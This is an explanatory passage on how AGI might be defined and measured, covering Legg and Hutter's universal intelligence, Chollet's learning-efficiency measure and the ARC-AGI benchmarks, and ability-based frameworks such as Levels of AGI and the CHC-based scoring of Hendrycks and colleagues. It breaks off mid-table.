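They also stress that some uncertainty doesn't shrink as data accumulates. Recent American election polls commonly get answers from fewer than 2% of the people they approach. Without an assumption about the rest, a candidate's true support could lie anywhere in a range at least 98 percentage points wide. Approaching ten times as many people doesn't narrow that range if the response rate stays the same. To narrow it, the pollster needs a different kind of data or a credible assumption about the people who didn't answer.

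The coin player has the advantage of seeing the coins whatever the guess. An agent that sees only the results of its own actions has the pollster's problem, because it learns nothing about the actions it never tries. It can sometimes solve this problem by experimenting, which is a good reason for Bennett to include useful experiments in his list.

### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted one measure that would apply to people, animals and machines. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered some seventy definitions and found that they had a lot in common. Most described an agent that interacts with an environment, succeeds at some goal and adapts to different goals and surroundings. From these Legg and Hutter took their own informal definition, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of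 environments". They then turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V(π, μ)

- Υ (upsilon) is the universal intelligence of the agent, the final score.
- π is the agent. It can be anything that takes in the history so far and chooses an action, including a person pressing buttons.
- μ is one environment, such as the coin game. It sends the agent observations and rewards.
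- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the *reference machine*.
- 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
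- Σ means that the products are added up over every environment in E.

A tester can't explain a goal to every possible agent, so the formula uses rewards instead, just as a dog trainer uses treats rather than instructions. The formula doesn't specify what the rewards are for.

The weights have to be unequal because there are infinitely many environments, and equal weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. IQ tests rely on the same principle. The expected answer to a question about what follows 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers and then gives 58.

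Narrow systems score very badly on this measure. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a crude learning program that keeps a table of its observations, actions and the rewards that followed, because that program can pick up at least some pattern in a great many environments, while Deep Blue only plays chess. If the shortest program for chess were 1,000 bits long, playing it perfectly would add only about 10<sup>−301</sup> to Deep Blue's score. Mastering any other single complicated activity would also add very little. A high score requires doing well in most simple environments and reasonably well in a huge number of complicated ones.

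Hutter had already described the agent with the highest possible score, AIXI, though no computer can run it. AIXI starts by treating the weights as probabilities, so an environment one bit simpler is twice as likely. It revises these probabilities as observations come in, much as the coin player does. Then it considers every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is therefore an expected-utility maximiser, but it gets its starting probabilities from the lengths of programs instead of making them up, as the coin player had to.

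A toy case with three environments shows how the sum works. The specialist gets full reward in B and none in the other two, while the generalist gets half the reward in all three.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Score Υ | | | 0.25 | 0.4375 |

The generalist wins comfortably, but this result depends on the reference machine used to measure complexity. On another machine, the shortest program for B might take one bit and the shortest for A two. The specialist would then score 0.5 and win, although neither agent had changed. The generalist would still score 0.4375, because an agent that does equally well in every environment gets the same total however the weights are rearranged among them.

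V is an average, so it doesn't show how consistent an agent's rewards are. An agent that always earns 0.5 gets the same score as one that earns 1 or 0 on the flip of a coin. Legg and Hutter chose averages to avoid rewarding luck. In one of their examples, a stranger points to twenty $10 notes one at a time and hands each over if the player says yes. By the thirteenth note any intelligent player says yes, and the stranger shoots the player, as planned from the start. A less intelligent player who said no would have survived, but saying yes was still the intelligent choice given what the player knew.

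That is a fair way to judge decisions, but a buyer may care a lot about consistent results. Most hospitals would prefer a program that helps every patient somewhat to one that cures half and kills half. They can express this preference in the measure only by changing the rewards, for instance by making the penalty for a death far larger than the reward for a cure.

### Computability and cost

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can find the Kolmogorov complexity of every input. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition is different from a test, and they compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern that a program could use to compress it significantly. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern, so statisticians check for many common ones. If mathematicians defined randomness as passing those checks, someone could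 build a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all.

A practical test can run an agent in a large sample of randomly generated environments and replace K with something computable, such as Levin complexity, which counts a program's running time as well as its length. José Hernández-Orallo had already used Levin complexity in the C-Test, a set of letter-sequence puzzles of calculated difficulty that has been given to people. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) worked on a practical version of the full measure, but warned that building one is not straightforward. The measure can still be approximated even though it is incomputable, but two testers who use different approximations may get different rankings.

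A deeper disagreement is over whether a definition of intelligence should mention limited resources, as Wang's does. Υ does not depend on how much computing power or energy an agent uses. Legg and Hutter argue that mentioning limits is unnecessary if they are a fact of life, and wrong if they are not, because it would be odd to deny that machines built on a vastly more powerful kind of computer were intelligent just because they had resources to spare. They add that nobody would call a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller.

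The rat example is persuasive about the ordinary meaning of "intelligence", but it is less helpful to anyone who has to pay for the machine. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that an agent could come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by looking up AIXI's first moves in a stored table, provided that the table covered enough steps. Legg and Hutter accept this kind of result, saying they don't care whether a machine is clever or "absurdly inefficient" as long as it works. Wang would consider the table-based agent the opposite of intelligent, since somebody has already supplied everything it needs. François Chollet makes a closely related objection that developers can give a system skill by supplying enough data.

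Υ measures one kind of efficiency, speed of learning, but doesn't count the computing resources an agent uses. An agent that takes a long time to work out its environment loses reward in the meantime, so it scores lower.

### The reference machine and the no-free-lunch theorem

Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of reference machine could change how agents rank, but they expected the difference between two simple machines to be minor for highly intelligent agents. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other by first running a translating program, so switching machines changes the Kolmogorov complexity K by at most the length of that program.

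But a few bits can matter a great deal, because each one doubles or halves a weight. In the toy case a single bit was enough. Eight years later, Jan Leike and Hutter described a reference machine that assigns a very short program to an environment where any agent that departs from some chosen policy gets no reward ever again. An AIXI that starts from this machine's weights follows the policy, however bad, as long as it expects more than a tiny reward from it. It never finds out that the punishment isn't real, because it would have to depart from the policy to do so. If the task is to predict a sequence of bits and the chosen policy gets only every third one right, AIXI will stick to that policy and do worse than random guessing.

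An agent's Legg-Hutter score also depends on the choice of reference machine. For any agent that a computer can run, even one that does nothing, Leike and Hutter can find a reference machine that puts its score very close to the maximum. Other reference machines put AIXI's score very close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

No one has found a satisfactory way to define a natural reference machine, so there is no agreed basis for excluding contrived ones such as Leike and Hutter's, which they agree are unnatural. Markus Müller tried to define naturalness by how easily machines can imitate one another, but found that the calculation has no solution. Requiring a machine to be easy to translate to and from a standard one still leaves the standard to be chosen. In practice, a tester can publish the reference machine and repeat the ranking on several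 others. If the order changes, the ranking reflects the choice of machine as much as the agents.

Goldfeder and colleagues cite the no-free-lunch theorem against general intelligence. According to the theorem, no learning method does better than any other when every possible problem counts the same. For example, suppose someone sees the first two bits of a three-bit sequence and has to predict the third. There are eight possible sequences. The rule "repeat the last bit" is right for 000, 011, 100 and 111, and the rule "switch" is right for the other four. Any other rule also gets four out of eight, because each pair of opening bits has one continuation that fits the rule and one that doesn't.

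Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply to them, because they don't weight all environments equally. If the two simplest sequences, 000 and 111, count double, "repeat" gets six points out of ten and "switch" gets four. The reply is sound, but it works only because of the weights, which depend on the reference machine. If alternating sequences were the simplest on that machine, "switch" would score higher.

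Dominitz and Manski question the weights for another reason. They know of no serious foundation for the belief that simple environments are more likely to be real, and they point out that the world contains both simple and complex things, from elementary particles to human societies. One can defend Legg and Hutter by reading the weights as a tester's choice of what to reward, which need not reflect what the world is like. Under that reading, the objection doesn't make the formula false, but people who care about other environments have no obligation to use it.

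### Which tasks, and in what mix

Angshul Majumdar's *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) lists nine conditions for AGI, including success across a varied mix of tasks, fast learning within a task, benefit from earlier tasks and tolerance of small changes. Each condition is defined relative to four things: a family of tasks, how often each task occurs, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of resources such as computing power, memory and time. Majumdar considers the claim "This system is AGI" undefined until the speaker specifies all four.

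Generality is relative to the test used to measure it. A short proof is that an agent that does well on one task and badly on another will pass a test containing only the first and fail a test containing only the second. This proof is valid, but nobody would accept a test with a single task as a test of generality. The conclusion still holds, because the toy case above shows the same reversal with three environments and a fairly modest change of weights.

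Majumdar's stronger claim, that "arbitrarily small" changes in the mix of tasks can remove an agent's AGI status, goes further than the theorem behind it. Suppose the pass mark is success on 95% of tasks. Under the theorem, an agent is certain to fail if more than 5% of the mix moves to a task it can't do. An agent that only just passes could fail after a tiny change of this kind. But one that succeeds on 99% of tasks will still pass if any 4% of the mix changes, even if it fails every new task. This is a reason to report an agent's margin as well as whether it passed.

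Majumdar also argues that no procedure can decide correctly, for every possible agent, whether it meets the conditions. This follows from Rice's theorem, a result in computer science. It is a problem for an AI that is supposed to certify its own general intelligence infallibly, but much less so for an outside tester with one agent and a fixed mix of tasks. If the agent succeeds on 990 out of 1,000 tasks drawn at random from the mix, its true success rate is very probably above 98%.

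A relative measure can still be useful. For example, a car's fuel consumption depends on how people drive it, so regulators test every car on the same published driving cycle. Universal intelligence already specifies three of Majumdar's four items: the tasks are all computable environments, the mix comes from program length, and the score is expected reward. It doesn't specify the fourth, a budget.

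### What to fix before applying a definition

Anyone who wants to use one of these definitions on a real system has to settle several things first.

- *The system.* Bennett argues that success depends on the software, the hardware it runs on and the environment together, so a score for the software alone means little. The tester should also state what training and stored knowledge the system starts with.
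- *The environments and their weights.* For universal intelligence this includes the reference machine. For a practical test it means a list of tasks and how much each counts.
- *The reward.* It should reflect how bad the failures are, and the tester should report how much results vary as well as the average.
- *The period.* Legg and Hutter compare an agent that earns 0.9 a round from the start with one that averages 0.2 for 80 rounds while it explores and then earns 1.0. The first is far ahead after 100 rounds, but the second overtakes it after 640.
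- *The resources.* These include computing power, energy, time and the number of attempts.

In the village clinic without a doctor, changing the weights alone can change which program scores higher. Suppose the clinic sees 990 routine patients a year and 10 with cholera. Program X treats 98% of the routine cases correctly and none of the cholera cases. Program Y treats 95% of the routine cases and 90% of the cholera cases correctly. If every patient counts the same, X scores 97% and Y scores 95%. If a cholera case counts fifty times as much as a routine one, because a mistake is likely to be fatal, X scores 65% and Y scores 93%.

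Y scores higher once one cholera case counts for more than 3.3 routine ones, so the clinic needs only a rough weight for cholera cases. It has to choose that weight before it sees the results. If it chooses afterwards, or lets the seller choose, the weight can be set to make either program win.

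## Testing how efficiently a system learns new tasks

A developer can make a program good at a game without improving its ability to learn, either by writing the strategy in by hand or by having the program play far more practice games than any person could. In a 2019 paper, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that a program can reach any level of skill at a task if it is given unlimited prior knowledge or training data. Skill alone is therefore poor evidence of how a program would handle a task nobody had prepared it for. Chollet wanted to also measure how much prior knowledge and training data a program needed to reach its level of skill, and he built a test called ARC with that in mind.

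### The cost of a skill

Chollet defines intelligence as *skill-acquisition efficiency*, which has four parts:

- *Scope* is the set of tasks over which the tester is measuring.
- *Priors* (P) are whatever useful knowledge the system has before it starts on a task, whether a programmer wrote it in or earlier training supplied it.
- *Experience* (E) is the relevant information the system takes in while learning the task.
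- *Generalisation difficulty* (GD) is how far the test goes beyond what the system's priors and training already cover. It is zero if the system can simply look up the answers.

Slightly simplified, a task on which the system reaches the required skill adds this much to its score:

value of the skill × GD / (P + E)

The full formula averages this over the tasks in the scope and over the ways of training the system. P, E and GD are fractions of the information in the shortest program that solves the task, so, like universal intelligence, they are impossible to calculate exactly.

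Suppose two programs learn to sort a company's complaint letters, and both reach 90% accuracy, one after 10 examples and the other after 10 million. Both start with the same slight knowledge of letters, so let P be 0.1 for each. For the first program, let E be 0.3 and GD be 0.8, which gives 0.8 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 2. The second program has seen far more examples, so let E be 3.9. Those examples include close matches for most of the test letters, so let GD be 0.2. Its result is 0.2 / (0.1 + 3.9) = 0.05, a fortieth of the first program's, although both programs are equally accurate.

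The assumption about equal priors matters a great deal because a language model that needs only ten examples has usually already been trained on a large part of the internet, including many complaints. Testers need to know what the system started with to judge whether learning from ten examples is impressive.

The agent from the previous section that copied good moves from a stored table gets no credit under this measure, because the table leaves it nothing to generalise. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to learning efficiency, but accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence. That seems right. A surgeon who took twice as long as others to train may now be the best in the hospital, and most patients would care more about the surgeon's skill than about how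 long it took to learn.

### The grid puzzles

The first version of the test, now called ARC-AGI-1, came out with the 2019 paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, up to 30 squares on a side. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In an easy puzzle, the rule might be to keep only the largest of several shapes and recolour it red.

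The design tries to control the quantities in Chollet's formula. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the puzzles require only "core knowledge", such as the idea that objects persist and the basics of geometry. The only experience a system gets with each puzzle is a few pairs of grids. Each puzzle has its own rule, and the official test puzzles are private, so that developers can't train on the answers.

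In the first competition, in 2020, the winner solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Making language models larger barely helped. The foundation that Chollet and Mike Knoop set up began running a yearly contest in 2024. ARC Prize (2024) reported that the best score rose from 33% to 55.5% during that year's contest. Much of the gain came from test-time training, in which a model continues to learn from the example pairs of the puzzle it is working on. That December, OpenAI's o3, one of the first models to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation.

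ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It had the same format, but its rules had several steps or depended on working out what a symbol stood for. The foundation tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people, who took about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 30 for the first version. ARC Prize reported a winning score of 24% in the 2025 contest, at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle.

Systems outside the contest, with no limit on spending, improved faster. IntuitionLabs lists a verified score of 54% in early December 2025 for a system from the startup Poetiq, then 83.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro and 84.6% for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think by March 2026. *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (The Decoder, 2025) reported that Poetiq also reached 75% on the public puzzles for just under $8 each, about forty times the contest winner's cost. The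 contest's grand prize required a score of 85% from a program running offline on limited hardware. Four teams passed 85% in 2026, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%.

The foundation suspects that the leading models gained some of this skill by training on ARC-like puzzles, perhaps without their developers intending it. A developer can have a model invent such puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked, millions of times over. The foundation's evidence comes from a run of Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt didn't mention ARC and showed the grids as plain numbers, but the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is ARC's own colour code. Gemini had clearly been trained on a lot of ARC material, though how much this raised its score is unknown.

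Some researchers have instead tried to score as high as possible with very little data or computing. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, describes a small model trained from scratch in an hour and a half, using only ARC puzzles. By Chollet's standard, its 44% may be a better result than 85% from a model trained on internet text, and Vakde considers ARC-AGI-1 still unbeaten as a test of learning from little data. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe a program that uses no neural network and scores 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at $0.000035 per puzzle. But they wrote the program's pattern-matchers themselves, so part of its skill comes from priors they built in.

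### The games

For ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, the foundation replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, the rules and the aim by experimenting. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. Only 25 of the games are public. The other 110 are harder and deliberately unlike the public ones.

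The human baseline comes from 486 members of the public. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level on the first attempt. On this basis the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, though a typical person may not be able to.

The score depends on how many actions a system needs. If the baseline for a level is *h* actions and the system takes *a*, its score for that level is

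min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²

A system that takes 20 actions on a level where the baseline is 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and the system gets nothing for a level it doesn't finish. The baseline *h* is roughly the median among people who finished the level, which excludes those who gave up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

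When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported little change in the spring, but scores then rose quickly. The middle column below shows results with ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. The last column shows results with a "provider adapter", a harness that uses the memory features the developer built for its model.

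| Model | Reported | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the adapter and at its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation found that once a leading model has worked out how a game operates, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. The foundation had expected that a model might win a game but still need much more exploration than a person. Astra kept notes in its own shorthand, such as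 "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a plan to move two mechanisms.

### Model, memory and money

Astra's two scores differ by 37 points because the harnesses differ in what the model can remember. OpenAI had already tested this in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest part of that record once it passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material instead of dropping it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output.

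ARC Prize still reports scores from the standard harness, because it allows a fair comparison between companies and because the foundation believes a future AGI should be able to cope with it. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people. The human testers had no notepad, but they did remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. The adapter also contains no advice about the games. By contrast, a handmade harness from a team at Duke University had evidently captured something about particular games. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another. The foundation is right to keep such results off its official leaderboard.

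The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, is half right. Memory made more difference to Astra's score than the amount of reasoning did. With the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7%, well above its best result without the adapter. But OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same kind of memory in July, and it scored only 38.3% on the easier public games. Most of the improvement since then must have come from the model.

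It is harder to be sure that the games were new to Astra. Keeping them private stops developers from training on the test itself, but not from training on many similar games. The foundation thinks this happened with the grid puzzles, but it doesn't discuss the possibility in its analysis of Astra. The private games differ from the public ones, which offers some protection, though probably less each year as developers build more games of this kind.

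The efficiency score counts only actions in the game. It doesn't count thinking or anything the model learned before the game began, although priors are one of the two terms in the denominator of Chollet's formula. It also leaves out cost, which ARC Prize publishes next to the scores. Astra's 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in that part of the test, while the human testers cost about $13 per game attempted. Entrants in the contest had to spend much less. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard, using an open model running for nine hours on a single graphics card, and credits many separate choices in design and training. The score therefore reflects Frieder's work as well as the model.

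The same choices come up in testing an ordinary product. Suppose the village clinic wants a program that can learn about a new disease during an outbreak. Legionnaires' disease would be useless as a test because every textbook covers it, and the program may have been trained on those textbooks. The clinic could instead ask a doctor to invent a disease, write ten case histories, and describe fifty new patients, some of whom have ordinary pneumonia. Trainee nurses would get the same ten histories for comparison. The program should run with the same memory settings it would have in actual use, and the clinic should record how many histories it needs to get 90% of patients right and how much each answer costs. A program that needs two hundred histories may do well eventually, but not in the first week of an outbreak. The doctor would have to invent another disease for the next test, in case the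 first one had ended up in training data.

### What a full score shows

When ARC Prize launched the third version of its test, it said that a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated this when Astra got a nearly perfect score. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games test only a small part of that, because they have fixed rules, a definite goal and no element of chance, unlike running a shop or raising a child.

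OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, said that the model "saturates" the test, and the company's president spoke of an "AGI era". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, was more guarded in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He called the result impressive and took Astra's symbolic notes as vindication, having argued for years that AI needs explicit models of the world. But he thought the key question was how robust this ability is, and suspected that Astra would have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

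Marcus and the foundation both accept that Astra can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, and neither thinks this settles how well it would do elsewhere. The result is still strong evidence against the view that such models can only repeat what they have seen. In March the foundation wrote that the latest reasoning models showed "limited ability to cover novel domains", but six months later a model was learning the foundation's private games in fewer moves than most of the people who finished them.

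The foundation describes ARC as a measure of the gap between AI and people, and releases a harder version when models catch up on the current one. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, will test whether systems can come up with new ideas. Each version can reveal a remaining gap, but a high score on one doesn't rule out others. Low scores can also be misleading. In the spring, GPT-5.5's score of 0.43% looked like an inability to learn, but by July it was clear that the test harness had been discarding the reasoning of every model it tested.

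## Scoring a system against the range of human abilities

ARC-AGI-3 tests one ability, working out the rules of an unfamiliar game. A system could get full marks and still be unable to follow a spoken conversation or remember what a user asked for yesterday. Several groups of researchers have therefore defined general intelligence by listing human abilities and scoring a system on each. They have to decide which abilities to include, how much each counts, and whether strength in one can make up for weakness in another.

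### Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, the paper that introduced Levels of AGI, examined nine earlier definitions and drew six principles from them:

1. Define AGI by what a system can do. How it does it, and whether it is conscious, are separate matters.
2. Measure both generality and performance.
3. Require cognitive tasks but not physical ones. The cognitive tasks must include metacognitive ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.
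4. Count what a system could do even if nobody has put it to work, since legal or ethical obstacles may keep a capable system out of use.
5. Choose tasks that people value in real life, even if they are hard to score automatically.
6. Describe stages on the way to AGI as well as the end point.

The second and sixth principles led to a grid. These are some of the placements from 2023:

| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
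|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from the early 1970s | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
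| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, AlphaZero | None |

From level 2 upwards, systems are compared with people who have the relevant skill. A system's English writing, for example, is compared only with that of adults who are fluent and literate in English. This makes "Competent AGI" harder to reach than it sounds. A radiologist of median ability would meet the standard for reading scans, but would translate Japanese worse than nearly every translator. If the list of tasks includes many such specialities, no single person would qualify as a competent general intelligence.

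The placements don't always follow this rule. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw. But most people aren't skilled illustrators, and DALL-E 2 might well have ranked lower against those who are, since it often drew hands with the wrong number of fingers.

A general system earns a level by meeting that level's standard on "most" cognitive tasks. In 2023 the leading chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, so they were Emerging overall. Morris and colleagues decline to set a percentage for "most", though they expect it to be very high and probably below 100%. A system that met the Competent standard on 80% of tasks would be Competent AGI to someone who takes "most" literally, but Emerging to someone who requires 95%. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways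 to AGI*, also object that the framework does not specify which tasks should count or how to sample them.

Autonomy has its own scale, which runs from 0, where a person does everything, to 5, where the AI is a fully autonomous agent. At levels 1 to 4, the AI is a tool, a consultant, a collaborator and an expert, respectively. A more capable system makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but people still choose which level to use. Morris and colleagues compare this with a fully self-driving car, which a learner may still need to drive by hand. A system can therefore have either generality or autonomy without the other.

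### Degrees of generality

In place of the grid's two columns for generality, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose five levels above zero in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*:

- G.1: one specific task, with no transfer even to closely related ones. They put AlphaGo here.
- G.2: a set of closely related tasks, such as board games. They put Waymo's self-driving car here, because driving is a bundle of related tasks.
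- G.3: several domains that call on different abilities, such as language and logic. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are both at this level.
- G.4: the majority of human cognitive domains.
- G.5: all of them.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's generality scale separates AlphaGo from AlphaZero, which also plays chess and shogi and so fits the description of G.2. Both count as narrow on the grid. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also rate Waymo's car as more autonomous than ChatGPT-3.5 but less general, which shows that a more autonomous system need not be more general.

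However, the performance required seems to fall as the level of generality rises. AlphaGo is credited with mastering its one task because it beats the best human players. ChatGPT-3.5 reaches G.3 because it can give advice, translate and look things up, though it did none of these nearly as well as AlphaGo plays Go. By AlphaGo's standard, it might not reach G.1. A level of generality needs to be stated with a level of performance, as in the grid.

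### Ten abilities from human intelligence tests

Neither of these frameworks comes with a test. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues tried to supply one in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. The abilities they test come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which underlies most modern IQ tests.

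Psychologists built CHC theory from more than a century of test results. They gave many people many different tests and used factor analysis, a statistical method, to find which scores rise and fall together. For example, people who know a lot of words also tend to know a lot of facts, so tests of vocabulary and of factual knowledge probably reflect one broader ability. The theory has three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. *AI Evaluation* (2014), which predates today's language models, proposed judging AI by its cognitive abilities and gave CHC theory as an example of how to list them.

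Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and made each worth a tenth of the total score. The table shows a sample task for each ability and two OpenAI models' scores out of ten.

| Ability | Sample task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
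| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a 14-day trip around flights and a meeting | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the ending of a story shared yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List palindromes; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
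| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quickly multiply 9 × 10 × 11 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

The test is a set of task descriptions that anyone can use to grade a system by hand, so two graders may reach different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer this to a fixed set of questions, which developers could train on. GPT-5's score of 57% is measured against someone who has mastered everything on the list, so it does not mean that the model matched 57% of people. The list includes naming the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, and many well-educated adults would fall short of full marks.

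Both models are now old, and newer ones would do better on some of these abilities. GPT-5 got none of the four points for avoiding invented facts. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, reported in April that GPT-5.5's largest gain was 14 points on a benchmark of knowledge and hallucination, though some of that gain may have come from knowing more facts rather than inventing fewer. GPT-5 also lost three points in on-the-spot reasoning, all on tasks that involve discovering rules, and the newer GPT-6 Astra is very good at discovering the rules of unfamiliar games. But full marks for reasoning would have raised GPT-5's total only to 60%, so even a large advance in one ability barely changes the total.

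### The choice of abilities and weights

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an analysis of competing definitions of AGI, credits CHC theory for having been developed independently of any attempt to judge AI. But testers must separately choose how to adapt the tests, what weights to use and what counts as a pass, and they should disclose those choices.

A system's score can depend heavily on which abilities are counted and how they are weighted. In one list, Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop CHC theory and co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, names sixteen broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), that paper's definition by Hendrycks and colleagues leaves out six physical or sensory ones, such as touch and smell. The researchers excluded these deliberately, to measure the mind rather than its sensors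 and limbs. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also starts from CHC theory but proposes a score that gives half the weight to sensorimotor ability, so a chatbot with no body could get at most 50%.

The weights within each ability are debatable too. Planning is worth one point out of a hundred in the Hendrycks test, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable, and say they weighted the ten broad abilities equally to prioritize breadth.

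Burnell and colleagues drew up a different list of ten abilities for Google DeepMind in March 2026. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. They left speed off the list because it depends partly on hardware, but they recommend measuring it separately.

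In the paper's method, people and machines do the same tasks under the same conditions, with the same tools. The resulting profile shows what percentage of the human sample the system beats on each faculty, with no overall score. The tasks should be private and varied in format, and an independent third party should be able to check them. The paper contains only hypothetical profiles, partly because good tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition are still scarce.

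Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the human median on even one of ten faculties has significant weaknesses, while one above the median on all ten would probably do well in many real situations. Most people would fail the second standard. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities tend to be correlated, but even if every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, the figure would be only about one in eleven. A profile should therefore show how far below the median a system falls, to distinguish a slight shortfall, which is normal for a person, from a severe one, such as remembering nothing from yesterday.

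### Turning ten scores into one

Suppose one system scores 60 out of 100 on all ten abilities, while another scores 100 on five and 20 on the other five. Both have a mean of 60. The geometric mean, found by multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root, is 60 for the even system but about 45 for the uneven one. Here are the results of several rules, with GPT-5's scores for comparison:

| Rule | Even system | Uneven system | GPT-5 |
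|---|---|---|---|
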